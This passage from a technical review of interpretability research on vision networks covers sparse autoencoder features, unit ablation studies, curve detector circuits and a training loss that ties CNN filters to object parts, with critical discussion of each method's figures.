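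The autoencoder also split up a unit that responds to curves at two very different angles, mainly into two features for single curves and a third for the double curve. Gorton suspected that the third was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. As λ increased, the double-curve feature became weaker and the single-curve features stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also means that the features an autoencoder finds depend partly on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton presents the results as examples, not as a systematic test.

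### Monosemanticity scores in CLIP

Pach and colleagues provide a systematic measure in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). Their monosemanticity score is high if the images that activate a unit or feature look alike to DINOv2. It averages the similarity of all pairs of images, and each pair counts in proportion to the product of the two activations:

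```
score = Σ a(n)·a(m)·similarity(n, m) / Σ a(n)·a(m)
```

(The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead, but then a feature that rarely fires could never score close to 1, as the best ones do.)

In each of five layers of a large CLIP transformer, the best original unit scored 0.01. When autoencoders had as many features as the layer had units, the best feature scored 0.57 to 0.73 for one type and 0.82 to 0.86 for the Matryoshka type. With 64 times as many features, the best scored 1.00 in every layer. The best of a larger set tends to score higher, but even with equal numbers of features and units, about 90 per cent of the features in the last layer scored higher than the original units.

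People broadly agreed with the score. In 1,000 questions, 71 online workers chose the more coherent of two sets of images, and the majority choice matched the score 79 per cent of the time. Agreement was 56 per cent when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 94 per cent when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

The gap between 0.01 and 0.57 still exaggerates the difference. Before computing the score, Pach and colleagues rescale each unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. A dictionary feature is inactive for most images, so those images get a weight of 0. An original CLIP unit has both positive and negative values, so an ordinary image falls somewhere in the middle of its range and might get a weight of 0.5. The many ordinary images outweigh the few that activate the unit most, and its score is low even if its top images look alike. These units are also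 entries of the transformer's token vectors or its final output, which have no ReLU to distinguish them from other directions. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about units in a CNN.

The features also lose information. Stricter limits on the average number of active features per image made the features clearer but reduced the share of variance in CLIP's activations that they accounted for. That share was 75 per cent with a limit of 50, 67 per cent with a limit of 20, and 31 per cent with a limit of one.

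### Three experiments with people

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared units and dictionary features in CNNs directly, with 481 participants. They tested 80 units from 43 layers of ResNet50 and 80 units from 11 layers of VGG16, and paired each unit with one dictionary feature as follows:

1. Find the 300 photographs that excite the unit most.
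2. Record the activations of the unit's whole layer on those photographs.
3. Learn a dictionary of ten features from these activations.
4. Keep the feature that is most often the strongest across the 300 photographs.

They used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) instead of a sparse autoencoder. NMF approximates a table of activations as the product of two smaller tables, one for the feature directions and one for how strongly each feature is present. Neither table can contain negative numbers, which suits layers that end in a ReLU because their activations are never negative. NMF also gives more consistent results across runs.

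Each participant saw either units or dictionary features. They did 40 trials of the two-choice task that Borowski and colleagues used, with photographs as references, and 392 people passed the quality checks.

The first experiment had the flaw described earlier, that people can answer by ruling out the wrong photograph. In one trial, they only had to notice that the weakly exciting photographs showed monkeys. In the second and third experiments, Colin and colleagues chose weakly exciting photographs from the same categories as the strongly exciting ones or from closely related categories.

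| Experiment | Network | Weakly exciting photographs | Units | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | any category | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet50 | matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Dictionary features did better than units in all three experiments, by 4 to 9 percentage points. The larger gap in the second experiment suggests that the flaw had helped units more than features. Colin and colleagues also estimated from gradients how much each unit or feature affected the label scores. Features were about as important as units in ResNet50 and slightly more important in VGG16, so irrelevance to the network's decisions does not explain why the features were clearer.

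The advantage of features seems to grow with depth. In ResNet50, accuracy for features rose towards the later layers (correlation 0.35), while accuracy for units hardly changed (0.09). In VGG16, the correlations were 0.38 for features and 0.24 for units, but the correlation for units was not significant after correcting for multiple tests. This fits the idea that deeper layers store more features in superposition. But the differences between the correlations are uncertain. If we treat units and features as independent samples, the difference is only about 1.7 standard errors in ResNet50 and 1.0 in VGG16.

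ResNet50's units were about as clear as VGG16's, but its features were clearer. Its features were also spread over more units, which Colin and colleagues take as a sign of more superposition. If they are right, studies that rank networks by their units, such as Zimmermann and colleagues' comparison of nine networks, may underrate networks that rely more on superposition.

Each dictionary came from only 300 photographs, chosen because they excited one unit, so the results may not hold for a dictionary of a whole layer. Keeping only the most common of the ten features leaves out whatever else a polysemantic unit responds to. When Colin and colleagues looked through the trials, they found that matching the categories had only partly solved the problem with the task.

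### Different runs, different features

A unit is part of the network, so two researchers who study unit 150 are studying the same thing, whereas a dictionary feature also depends on how the dictionary was trained. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on a language model several times, changing only the random starting weights. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features, only 30 per cent were shared between runs. They recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to break down a layer's activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

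Vision models have the same problem. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, paired up the features from two runs as well as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The table gives the results for DINOv2, along with the share of the variance in its activations that each method captured:

| Method | Similarity between runs | Variance captured |
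|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 0.54 | 90% |
| Autoencoder with a penalty on activity | 0.71 | 84% |
| Two variants of NMF | 0.93 | 55% and 67% |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 0.93 | 89% |

Changing as little as 5 or 10 per cent of the training data had a similar effect to changing the starting weights. Fel and colleagues say that, as a first approximation, a similarity of about 0.5 means half the features reappear in a new run. But the same average could arise if every feature shifted considerably.

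Fel and colleagues' proposed solution is the archetypal autoencoder in the last row, which requires each feature direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors. The relaxed version allows small departures from this average. An ordinary autoencoder can learn any direction, including one that real images never produce. They warn that such a direction may not activate any real mechanism in the network.

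Another test measured whether dictionaries contain directions the network is known to use, which are the weights its last layer applies for each class. With 32,000 features, the TopK feature closest to each class direction had an average similarity to it of 0.17 in ConvNeXt and 0.31 in ResNet50, compared with 0.56 and 0.62 for the relaxed archetypal version. This is a real weakness of ordinary autoencoders, though the test may favour the archetypal method, because averages of real activations are likely to resemble class averages. In a more independent test, which used collages of known objects, the pure archetypal version detected the objects with about 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 82 per cent for TopK.

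Unstable features may be less of a problem than they seem. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and keep the model's predictions accurate, while each unstable feature has little effect. In an artificial example with known features, different runs found the same subspace but divided it into different features. This resembles describing a flat surface with a pair of axes whose rotation is arbitrary.

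Later layers of InceptionV1 consist of parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and many features are also spread across several branches. Gorton found this by training autoencoders on all branches together. He had first trained them on one branch at a time, expecting each feature to stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best. Even the features most concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch of one layer, many of them curve detectors, had only about 80 per cent of their positive weight there. No single filter computes such a feature, so explaining how it arises requires explaining many filters together.

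In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) grouped images with similar activations in an early layer of a ResNet50 and used the centre of each group as a direction. The top images for these directions looked more alike than those for single units or for a sparse autoencoder's features. But the directions already had this advantage over single units before the network was trained, so a method can find clear directions that reflect regularities in the images rather than anything the network has learned. Training did change what the directions responded to, from simple properties such as colour to the class of the object.

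### How both results can hold

In the rotation experiment, units are clearer than random directions, but some directions chosen in the dictionary experiments are clearer than units. A layer of 256 units can have thousands of clear directions that a random rotation would almost certainly miss, because the chance that a random direction has a cosine similarity of even 0.5 with a given one is less than one in a trillion. The loss of 80 per cent of the detectors after rotation is therefore not evidence against superposition.

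The dictionary features of Colin and colleagues also mix units less evenly than random directions do. On their scale, 1 means a feature uses a single unit and 0 means it uses all units equally. Features averaged 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16, while a random direction would score about 0.2 if the signs of its weights are ignored. The features are still broad mixtures, since a score of 0.40 in a layer of 256 units is equivalent to mixing 100 of them equally. Their clarity must therefore come mainly from fitting the directions to the data rather than from using only a few units.

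Klindt and colleagues found both effects within one layer by adding the activations of every pair of units. Most sums had top images that were less similar to each other than those of the better unit in the pair, consistent with the rotation experiment, but a good fraction had more similar ones, consistent with superposition. Adding another unit helped least for the units that were clearest on their own, so a dictionary is likely to help most with the units that are hardest to explain.

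## Switching units off and tracing their connections

A unit or direction can respond clearly to lamps and still have no effect on any label. Researchers measure its effect by ablating it, which means fixing its value so that it no longer depends on the image, and recording how the network's output changes. Tracing its connections takes much longer but can reveal how the unit gets its input and which later units use its output.

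### How to ablate a unit

A typical experiment on a CNN goes as follows:

1. Run a set of test images through the network and record its accuracy, both overall and for each class.
2. Set every value in one unit's feature map to zero for all images, and leave the rest of the network as it is.
3. Run the same images again and subtract the new accuracies from the old ones.
4. Restore the unit and repeat with the next one.

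Researchers don't retrain the network after step 2, because it might learn to do without the unit.

Switching a unit off usually means setting it to zero, and the main alternative is setting it to its mean over many images. Suppose a lamp unit has a value of 10 for five photographs out of 100 and 0 for the rest, so its mean is 0.5. Setting it to zero changes its value for only those five photographs, while setting it to the mean changes its value for all 100. Now suppose a second unit always has a value of 5, and a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(lamp + constant − 5). Setting the constant unit to its mean changes nothing, but setting it to zero makes the next-layer unit output 0 for every lamp value up to 5, so the constant unit looks essential even though it carries no information about the image.

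In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues switched off more and more units in CNNs trained on CIFAR-10, fixing each unit's activation at either zero or its mean. Using means did significantly more damage. One likely reason is that many ReLU units are usually at zero anyway, whereas setting hundreds of units to their means makes them all slightly active at once, which no photograph does. Morcos and colleagues also warn that fixing a unit at a value it rarely takes would probably hurt performance drastically. If zeros and means give very different results, at least part of the damage probably comes from the replacement value rather than the loss of information.

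### Class selectivity and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues tested whether a network depends most on its most class-selective units. They ablated single units in a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer CNN trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They compared each unit's selectivity with how much its removal increased the loss on test images.

The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was only 0.10 in the digit network. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.43, so more selective units tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, selective units mattered no more than others. Combining layers could by itself produce a negative correlation, because selectivity rises with depth and ablation did less damage in later layers. When Morcos and colleagues examined each layer separately, the negative correlation came mostly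 from early layers, and later layers showed no clear relationship.

They also removed units in groups. Networks trained on partly random labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy faster as more units were removed than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correct labels, the five that did best on new images withstood the removals better than the five that did worst. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values during training, made networks more robust to removals and their units less selective.

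Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might harm a network and methods such as activation maximisation might be misleading. But they point out that they measured selectivity only for classes, not for other features. A unit that responds to lamps in bedrooms, living rooms and hotel rooms has low class selectivity, even if it detects lamps well.

### Large losses in a few classes

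Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, also removed single units, but measured accuracy for each class. Unit 115 in conv5 of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. More than half of the conv5 units, when removed individually, lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

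These results are compatible because every class has the same number of test images, so the overall loss is the average of the class losses. An overall loss of 0.2 points means that the class losses add up to 0.2 × 365 = 73 points. Youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of these points, and the other classes lose the remaining 35, an average of about 0.1 points each.

The choice of measure can even reverse the ranking of two units. Suppose only one class uses unit A, while every class uses unit B a little:

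| Unit removed | Loss in one class | Loss in each of the other 364 | Overall loss | Largest class loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (selective) | 23 | 0 | 0.06 | 23 |
| B (not selective) | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

Switching off B lowers overall accuracy about 16 times as much as switching off A, but switching off A causes a loss 23 times as large in the worst-affected class. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in AlexNet, where switching off more selective units tended to cause smaller overall losses but larger losses in the worst-affected class. Their measurements agree with those of Morcos and colleagues but undermine the conclusion that selective units are unimportant.

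The largest of 365 class losses will be partly due to chance. To test whether chance could explain the results, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer at random, as in the earlier test of concept detectors, and removed random directions instead of units. The largest class losses were smaller for random directions, so chance alone does not explain the results for units. The bed unit's effect is also too large to be noise, since a loss of 23 points amounts to 46 of the 200 test photographs of youth hostels.

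Zhou and colleagues then tried to predict which class removing a unit would harm most, using only the unit's selectivity or its overlap with labelled concepts. They fitted a simple classifier to units from three copies of AlexNet and tested it on units from two others. It picked the right class out of 365 for 38 to 39 per cent of units. What a unit responds to therefore helps predict which class depends on it, although most of the predictions are wrong.

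Removing larger groups of units also affects classes unevenly. When *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed 10 or 25 per cent of the filters in single layers of VGG-19, some classes lost much more accuracy than average, while others improved.

### The units behind "ski resort"

Bau and colleagues tested whether a VGG-16 network trained on Places relies on only a few units to recognize a class. They set each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer to zero in turn, and ranked the units by how much this reduced the network's ability to tell ski resorts from all other scenes. They ranked the units on training images and measured the results on different images, because some units could rank highly by chance.

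The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. According to Feucht and Bau, removing the snow unit alone lowered accuracy for ski resorts by 9 to 10 per cent. The table shows what happened when Bau and colleagues removed several units at once. The middle column is balanced accuracy, so guessing would score 50 per cent:

| Units removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 scenes |
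|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a balanced accuracy of 81.4 per cent means it recognises about 63 per cent of ski resorts. That share falls to 28 per cent without the top four units and 7 per cent without the top 20. Other classes gave similar results. On average, removing a class's top 20 units reduced its balanced accuracy to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

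This is strong evidence that the network needs those 20 units to recognise ski resorts, but weaker evidence that they are enough, because most of the other scenes contain no snow and are easy to rule out. If the network, using only those 20 units, misclassified every photograph from five other snowy classes as a ski resort, its error rate on other scenes would be only 5/364, or 1.4 per cent.

A unit is usually important to several classes. The top-four lists for 365 classes have 365 × 4 = 1,460 places, filled from 512 units, so the average unit is in the top four for 2.9 classes. By the same calculation, it is in the top 20 for about 14. The places are not evenly shared, and Bau and colleagues found that units in the top four for more classes matched concepts better, while units important to one class or none were harder to interpret.

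As a separate check on the ablation results, Bau and colleagues used a standard adversarial attack to make tiny pixel changes that turned the label "ski resort" into "bedroom". The changes weakened the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and strengthened those for beds, people's heads and sofas. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those that ablation had shown to be important for the old and new labels.

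Researchers can also force units on. In a network that generates pictures of churches, Bau and colleagues took 20 units that matched doors and set them to a high value at a chosen spot. Doors often appeared on buildings, especially where there was already a window, but hardly ever in trees or the sky. The effect of a unit therefore depends on the values of the other units.

### Backup units

Ablation can miss an important unit if another unit does the same job. Suppose two units, a and b, both have a value of 2 when the image contains a lamp, and the network answers "bedroom" if a + b is greater than 1.5. Removing either unit leaves a sum of 2, so the answer stays the same. Removing both leaves 0, and the network no longer answers "bedroom". Testing one unit at a time would suggest that neither matters.

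Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed units cumulatively, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five conv5 units this way lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units had almost no effect. The losses from the chosen units may be somewhat overstated, because Zhou and colleagues seem to have chosen and tested them on the same images.

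How much redundancy a network has depends on its training. Dropout switches off random units at each training step, which encourages information to be spread across units. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to half of the conv5 units at a time, the largest drops in class accuracy from removing a conv5 unit became much smaller, but those from removing a conv4 unit grew. In the digit networks of Morcos and colleagues, dropout protected against removing units up to about the fraction switched off in training. Beyond that, accuracy fell quickly in networks that had memorised random labels.

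*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that removing units, however many, can show that a trained network relies on its selective units, but not that it needed to learn them. A network that recognises bedrooms with a bed unit might have learned to do so equally well with less selective units. Testing whether selectivity is necessary requires training networks with more or less of it. Ablation results also depend on how many units are removed at once. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes experiments in which selectivity seemed unhelpful when researchers removed single units, but mildly beneficial when they removed several.

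### Ten curve detectors

The most thorough study of a family of units is *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), which combined several kinds of evidence about ten curve detectors in layer 3b of InceptionV1. Images synthesised to activate these units always showed curves, even when the search rewarded variety. The researchers then studied unit 379 across its whole range of activations. It was active in only 11 per cent of cases, and strong activations were very rare.

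Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand, without seeing the unit's activations, into four categories: curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and images without a curve. The images came in equal numbers from each part of the unit's activation range. Strong activations nearly always meant a curve at the right angle. But most of the curves were in images where the unit was weakly active or inactive, because such images are much more common.

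To allow for this, the researchers weighted each activation by its size. For example, an activation of 10 that occurs in 1 per cent of cases contributes as much to the unit's average as an activation of 1 that occurs in 10 per cent. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the unit's total activity. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to noise and to faint curves that Cammarata overlooked. They found many such curves by visualising which units in the previous layer had excited unit 379. But most of those units detect lines and simpler curves, so the visualisations might look curved even if the image contained no curve.

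The next test used tuning curves, which plot a unit's response against one property of the stimulus. The researchers took photographs that excited a curve detector and rotated them step by step. As the curve in the photograph turned away from the unit's preferred angle, the unit's response fell in a bell shape and the next unit's response rose. Together the ten units covered most angles but left two large gaps and some smaller ones. Units that respond to two different angles partly fill these gaps.

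By drawing curves, the researchers could vary one property at a time. Some simple drawings raised a unit's response as much as 24 standard deviations above its average response to photographs. The units tolerated a wide range of radii and mostly ignored colour and whether the shape was filled in. They also responded weakly to straight edges, which suggested that they might detect any shape with the right orientation. To test this, the researchers drew sharp corners and gradually rounded them into arcs. The units responded more strongly as the shapes became rounder, which supports the explanation that they detect curves.

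In the drawings, changes in angle or curvature that a person could barely see sometimes changed a unit's response by several standard deviations. "Curve detector" is therefore a good description of what these units generally respond to, but it does not predict every response accurately.

### Reading the weights

None of these tests explain how a unit detects a curve. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, looked for the answer in the weights between the curve detectors and simpler curve detectors one layer earlier. The weights from one earlier unit form a 5 × 5 grid. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers, leaving out the last two rows, which contain only zeros:

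```
from an early detector       from an early detector
for the same angle           for the opposite angle

 0   1   1   1   0            0  -1  -1  -1   0
 1   0   0   0   1           -1   0   0   0  -1
 0   0   0   0   0            0   0   0   0   0
```

The positive weights are arranged in an arch. If an arch in the image gives the first early detector a value of 1 at all five of these positions, the sum is 5 and the later unit fires. If only the second early detector is active there, the sum is −5, which ReLU sets to 0. A texture of small curves in both directions activates both detectors and gives 5 − 5 = 0. The later unit therefore responds to short curves that line up into a longer one, but not to curved texture in general.

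Olah and colleagues found this arrangement for every pair of early and later curve detectors with similar angles. The pattern of weights rotates with the later unit's preferred angle, so explaining one unit largely explains the others. In the next layer, units that detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature use the curve detectors' output.

This explanation has two gaps. Many small weights have no known role, and together they might matter. The grids are also slightly idealised, because Olah and colleagues multiplied two sets of weights together, ignoring the ReLU that the network applies between them.

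To check the explanation, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the curve detectors from scratch in *Curve Circuits*, setting the weights by hand according to the rules they had read from the network. Under these rules, edges combine into lines, and lines and small curves combine into larger curves. The resulting network had about 50,000 weights and responded to drawn curves similarly to the original across a range of angles and radii. This is good evidence that the rules are enough to produce a curve detector, but not that they cover everything the original does. The handmade units performed less well on colours and textures.

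### What tracing adds to ablation

Ablation measures how much the output depends on a unit. The weights show which inputs excite or inhibit the unit and where in the image those inputs have to be. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right. These pathways inhibit each other, and a later unit combines them to respond to heads facing either way. This suggests that removing a unit from one pathway should mainly affect animals facing that way. When researchers removed the unit for right-facing heads and necks, the network did misclassify animals facing right. Measuring accuracy over whole classes would have obscured this effect, because each class includes animals facing both ways.

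Tracing can also find features that are spread over several units. One unit in a middle layer of InceptionV1 detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car information over several units that mainly respond to dogs. This looks like superposition in a real network, and ablating one of the dog units might have only a small effect on how the network recognizes cars.

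But weights are only as easy to interpret as the units they connect. If two connected units each respond to five unrelated patterns, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. Tracing is also slow. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the ten curve detectors but spent months, though they say the basics were clear almost immediately.

### Recent causal tests

Instead of measuring accuracy, Bocini measured how far a unit moves the embedding, the list of 640 numbers with which CLIP represents an image. For the ten highly selective units mentioned earlier, he multiplied the feature map by 0 and then by 2, and calculated

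```
shift = |new embedding − old embedding| / |old embedding|
```

The unit's causal score is based on the average shift over about 30 images of the concept it responds to. Bocini first checked that multiplying by 1 reproduced the original embedding almost exactly, so that errors in the procedure would not be mistaken for effects of the unit.

The method works without class labels and can detect changes too small to alter a decision. But a large shift shows only that the embedding moved, not whether the unit makes it more or less lamp-like. Doubling an already high activation may also push it outside its normal range. Without less selective units for comparison, the study cannot test whether selective units have larger effects.

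Another approach looks for the connections a network uses to recognise a whole category. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* found that the circuits for different categories share from less than 1 per cent to more than 99 per cent of their parts. It suggests that the full network uses inhibition to keep competing pathways from interfering with one another. If so, removing a unit could affect a category that the unit never responds to, because the unit would no longer inhibit a competing pathway.

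## A training loss that ties each filter to one object part

The methods described so far explain networks trained in the ordinary way, whether or not their units have clear meanings. Researchers can also change the training to make units easier to explain. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017; presented at CVPR 2018) did this with a filter loss, which rewards a filter for responding at a single place in an image, and only in images of a single category. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) repeated the method and added control experiments that change how the first results should be interpreted.

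The filter loss is meant to produce separate filters for a cat's head and its legs, instead of one filter that responds to both. The training images have only the usual category labels, with no heads or legs marked.

The method assumes that an object part appears only once on an object, and that a pattern found in several places is probably a texture or a colour. The left and right eyes therefore need separate filters, which Zhang and colleagues find reasonable because the surroundings of the two eyes are mirror images. The loss does not use named parts, so a filter can also learn to detect a region without a name, such as the place where the torso joins the tail.

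### One template for each position

Let x be a filter's feature map for one image, an n × n grid of values after the ReLU. The part could be anywhere, so the method prepares n² positive templates, one for each position μ, and one negative template for images of other categories. Each template is a grid of weights of the same size as the feature map:

```
positive template for position μ:   t(i,j) = τ · max(1 − β·d/n, −1)
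negative template:                  t(i,j) = −τ
```

Here d is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from (i,j) to μ, β sets how quickly the weights fall with distance, and τ is a small positive number. Zhang and colleagues set β to 4 and τ to 0.5/n².

The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 produces maps of 14 × 14 values, so each of its filters has 196 positive templates and one negative one. In a positive template, the weights fall by 4/14 of τ per step:

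| Steps from μ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, in units of τ | 1 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.14 | −0.14 | −0.43 | −0.71 | −1 |

The weights are positive up to a distance of 3 and reach their lowest value at a distance of 7. The positive weights form a diamond of at most 25 positions, about an eighth of the map.

To measure how well a map fits a template, the method multiplies each activation by the weight at the same position and adds up the products. The table shows the fit, in units of τ, for four simple maps:

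| Feature map | Fit with the best positive template | Fit with the negative template |
|---|---|---|
| One activation of 10 | 10 | −10 |
| An activation of 10 with a 6 beside it | 14.3 | −16 |
| Two activations of 10, eight steps apart | 0 | −20 |
| No activity | 0 | 0 |

A compact group of activations fits well, but a second peak far from the first cancels it out.

### The mask

The templates have two uses. The first is as a mask in the forward pass. The network finds the position with the highest activation, multiplies the feature map by the template for that position, and sets any negative results to zero. The next layer therefore receives at most 25 of the 196 values, and those closest to the peak get the most weight.

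The network applies a positive template to every image because the label of a new image is unknown. Even a picture of a car therefore gets a mask around the point where the cat filter responds most. The mask does not depend on the loss, so one can train a network with the mask alone, as in the 2019 experiments.

### The loss as mutual information

The second use is in the loss. Zhang and colleagues first turn the fit into a probability:

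```
p(x|T) = exp(fit of x with T) / Z(T)
p(x)   = Σ p(T) · p(x|T)              summed over all templates T
```

Z(T) is the sum of exp(fit) over the feature maps of all training images, so p(x|T) is map x's share of that sum. A silent map has a fit of 0 with every template, but it goes with the negative template because every active map has a fit below 0 there, which leaves the silent maps with the largest shares.

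The loss is the negative of the mutual information between maps and templates:

```
loss = − Σ p(T) Σ p(x|T) · log( p(x|T) / p(x) )
         T       x
```

Mutual information measures how much a feature map reveals about which template applies. It is zero if the maps reveal nothing, and highest if every map clearly belongs to one template.

Each positive template has a prior probability p(T) of α/n², and the negative template has 1 − α. The experiments set α = n²/(1 + n²), so all 197 templates in the 14 × 14 case have the same prior probability, 1/197. This makes the part's absence only as probable as its presence at any single position, although in a task with 30 kinds of animal the part is absent from most images.

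### One term for the category and one for the location

Mutual information equals the uncertainty about the template before seeing the map, H(T), minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards, H(T|X). The loss is its negative:

```
loss = −H(T) + H(T|X)
```

The priors fix H(T), which is log₂ 197 = 7.6 bits in the example, so training can only reduce H(T|X). This remaining uncertainty has two parts. For one map, let q be the total probability of all positive templates, and let r(μ) be the share of q that belongs to position μ. The negative template then has probability 1 − q and the template for μ has probability q·r(μ). The uncertainty for this map is

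```
  −(1 − q)·log(1 − q) − Σ q·r(μ)·log( q·r(μ) )

= [ −(1 − q)·log(1 − q) − q·log q ]  +  q · [ −Σ r(μ)·log r(μ) ]
            category term                       location term
```

The second line follows because log(q·r) = log q + log r and the shares r(μ) add up to 1. Averaging over all maps gives H(T|X).

Suppose the negative template has a probability of 0.2 and two positions have 0.4 each. The category term is 0.72 bits. Choosing between two equally likely positions adds one bit, which is multiplied by their combined probability of 0.8, so the location term is 0.8 bits. The total is 1.52 bits. Computing the uncertainty directly from 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 gives the same result.

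The category term is small if the map shows clearly whether the image belongs to the filter's category. The location term is small if the filter responds in only one place. Both papers omit the minus sign from the location entropy. As printed, the formula would reward a filter for spreading its activity over the whole map, but the text makes clear that the opposite is intended.

### The gradient and the choice of category

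Computing the exact gradient would require a sum over all 197 templates for every map. Zhang and colleagues keep only one, T̂. If the image belongs to the filter's category, T̂ is the positive template at the peak of the map, and otherwise it is the negative template. The gradient for the activation at position (i,j) is then approximately

```
−p(T̂) · p(x|T̂) · t̂(i,j) · log( p(x|T̂) / p(x) )
```

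(The main text of both papers leaves out the first minus sign, but the derivation in the appendix includes it.) As long as the map fits T̂ better than it fits the templates on average, the logarithm is positive. Training then raises activations within three steps of the peak and lowers those further away. In images of other categories, all the weights are negative, so training lowers every activation.

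Only one template is kept because exp(fit) should be far larger for T̂ than for any other, but this is doubtful for templates at neighbouring positions. In one of the 2019 experiments, VGG-16 filters had an average peak of 949 on images of their own category. A lone peak of that size gives an exp(fit) of about 11 for the template at the peak and 5.6 for the template one step away. The error may not matter much, because neighbouring templates have similar weights and would change the activations in much the same way.

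A filter's category is the one whose images produce the highest total activation on average, so it isn't chosen in advance. If a filter responds slightly more to cats than to other categories, its category is "cat", and the loss then suppresses its response to everything else.

The filter loss updates the network's weights through ordinary backpropagation. The gradient at each activation is the classification loss gradient plus a small multiple of the filter loss gradient. In the first paper, the multiplier was five millionths of the filter's average peak activation. In the extension, it also shrank during training.

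### The networks and the images

Zhang and colleagues modified AlexNet, VGG-16, and two shallower relatives of VGG-16, VGG-M and VGG-S. They applied the mask and the loss to the last convolutional layer and to a new one they added on top of it. All the networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, except in the new layer and the final layers that compute the label.

The training and test images came from three datasets in which people had marked the parts of animals. Pascal VOC Part has detailed outlines of the parts of six kinds of animal, the ILSVRC 2013 animal-part data has boxes around the heads and legs of 30 kinds of animal, and CUB200-2011 has 11,800 photographs of birds with 15 marked points. Zhang and colleagues used the marks only to evaluate the filters.

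In the single-category task, a network had to distinguish photographs cropped to one kind of animal from other random images. In the multi-category task, it had to distinguish all six or all 30 kinds from one another.

### Overlap with marked parts

The first measure, part interpretability, is a stricter variant of the IoU test in Network Dissection. It uses the same activation threshold, the top 0.5 per cent, but only four or five large parts, such as the head and the torso. A filter matches a part in a photograph if the IoU there is above 0.2. If the two regions are the same size, this means that they share at least a third of their area. The filter's score is the share of photographs in which it matches its best part. The table gives the average over all filters for the Pascal animals:

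| Network | One category, ordinary | One category, with filter loss | Six categories, ordinary | Six categories, with filter loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 | – | – |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 0.502 | 0.734 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 0.435 | 0.601 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 0.723 | 0.897 |

A typical filter in the modified VGG-16 for one category matched its part in 77 per cent of photographs, compared with 50 per cent in the ordinary network.

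VGG-S improved much less. Its score rose only from 0.235 to 0.291 for cows and fell from 0.287 to 0.251 for sheep. But it did about as well as the other networks on the second measure, which uses only the position of the peak, so the estimated size of the regions may be part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues drew the filters' fields in their figures with the occlusion procedure described earlier, but for this comparison they put a round field of approximate size around each strong activation.

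The measure also favours the kind of activity that the mask produces. In a 14 × 14 map, 0.5 per cent of positions is about one per image, so a filter does best if it has one strong response in every photograph. An ordinary filter that has several strong responses in some photographs will have none in others, and those count as failures. Zhang and colleagues computed the scores after applying the mask, which had already removed everything far from the peak. They also cropped the photographs to the animal, so the torso often fills much of the picture and a compact region near the middle could match it fairly easily.

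### Stability of the location

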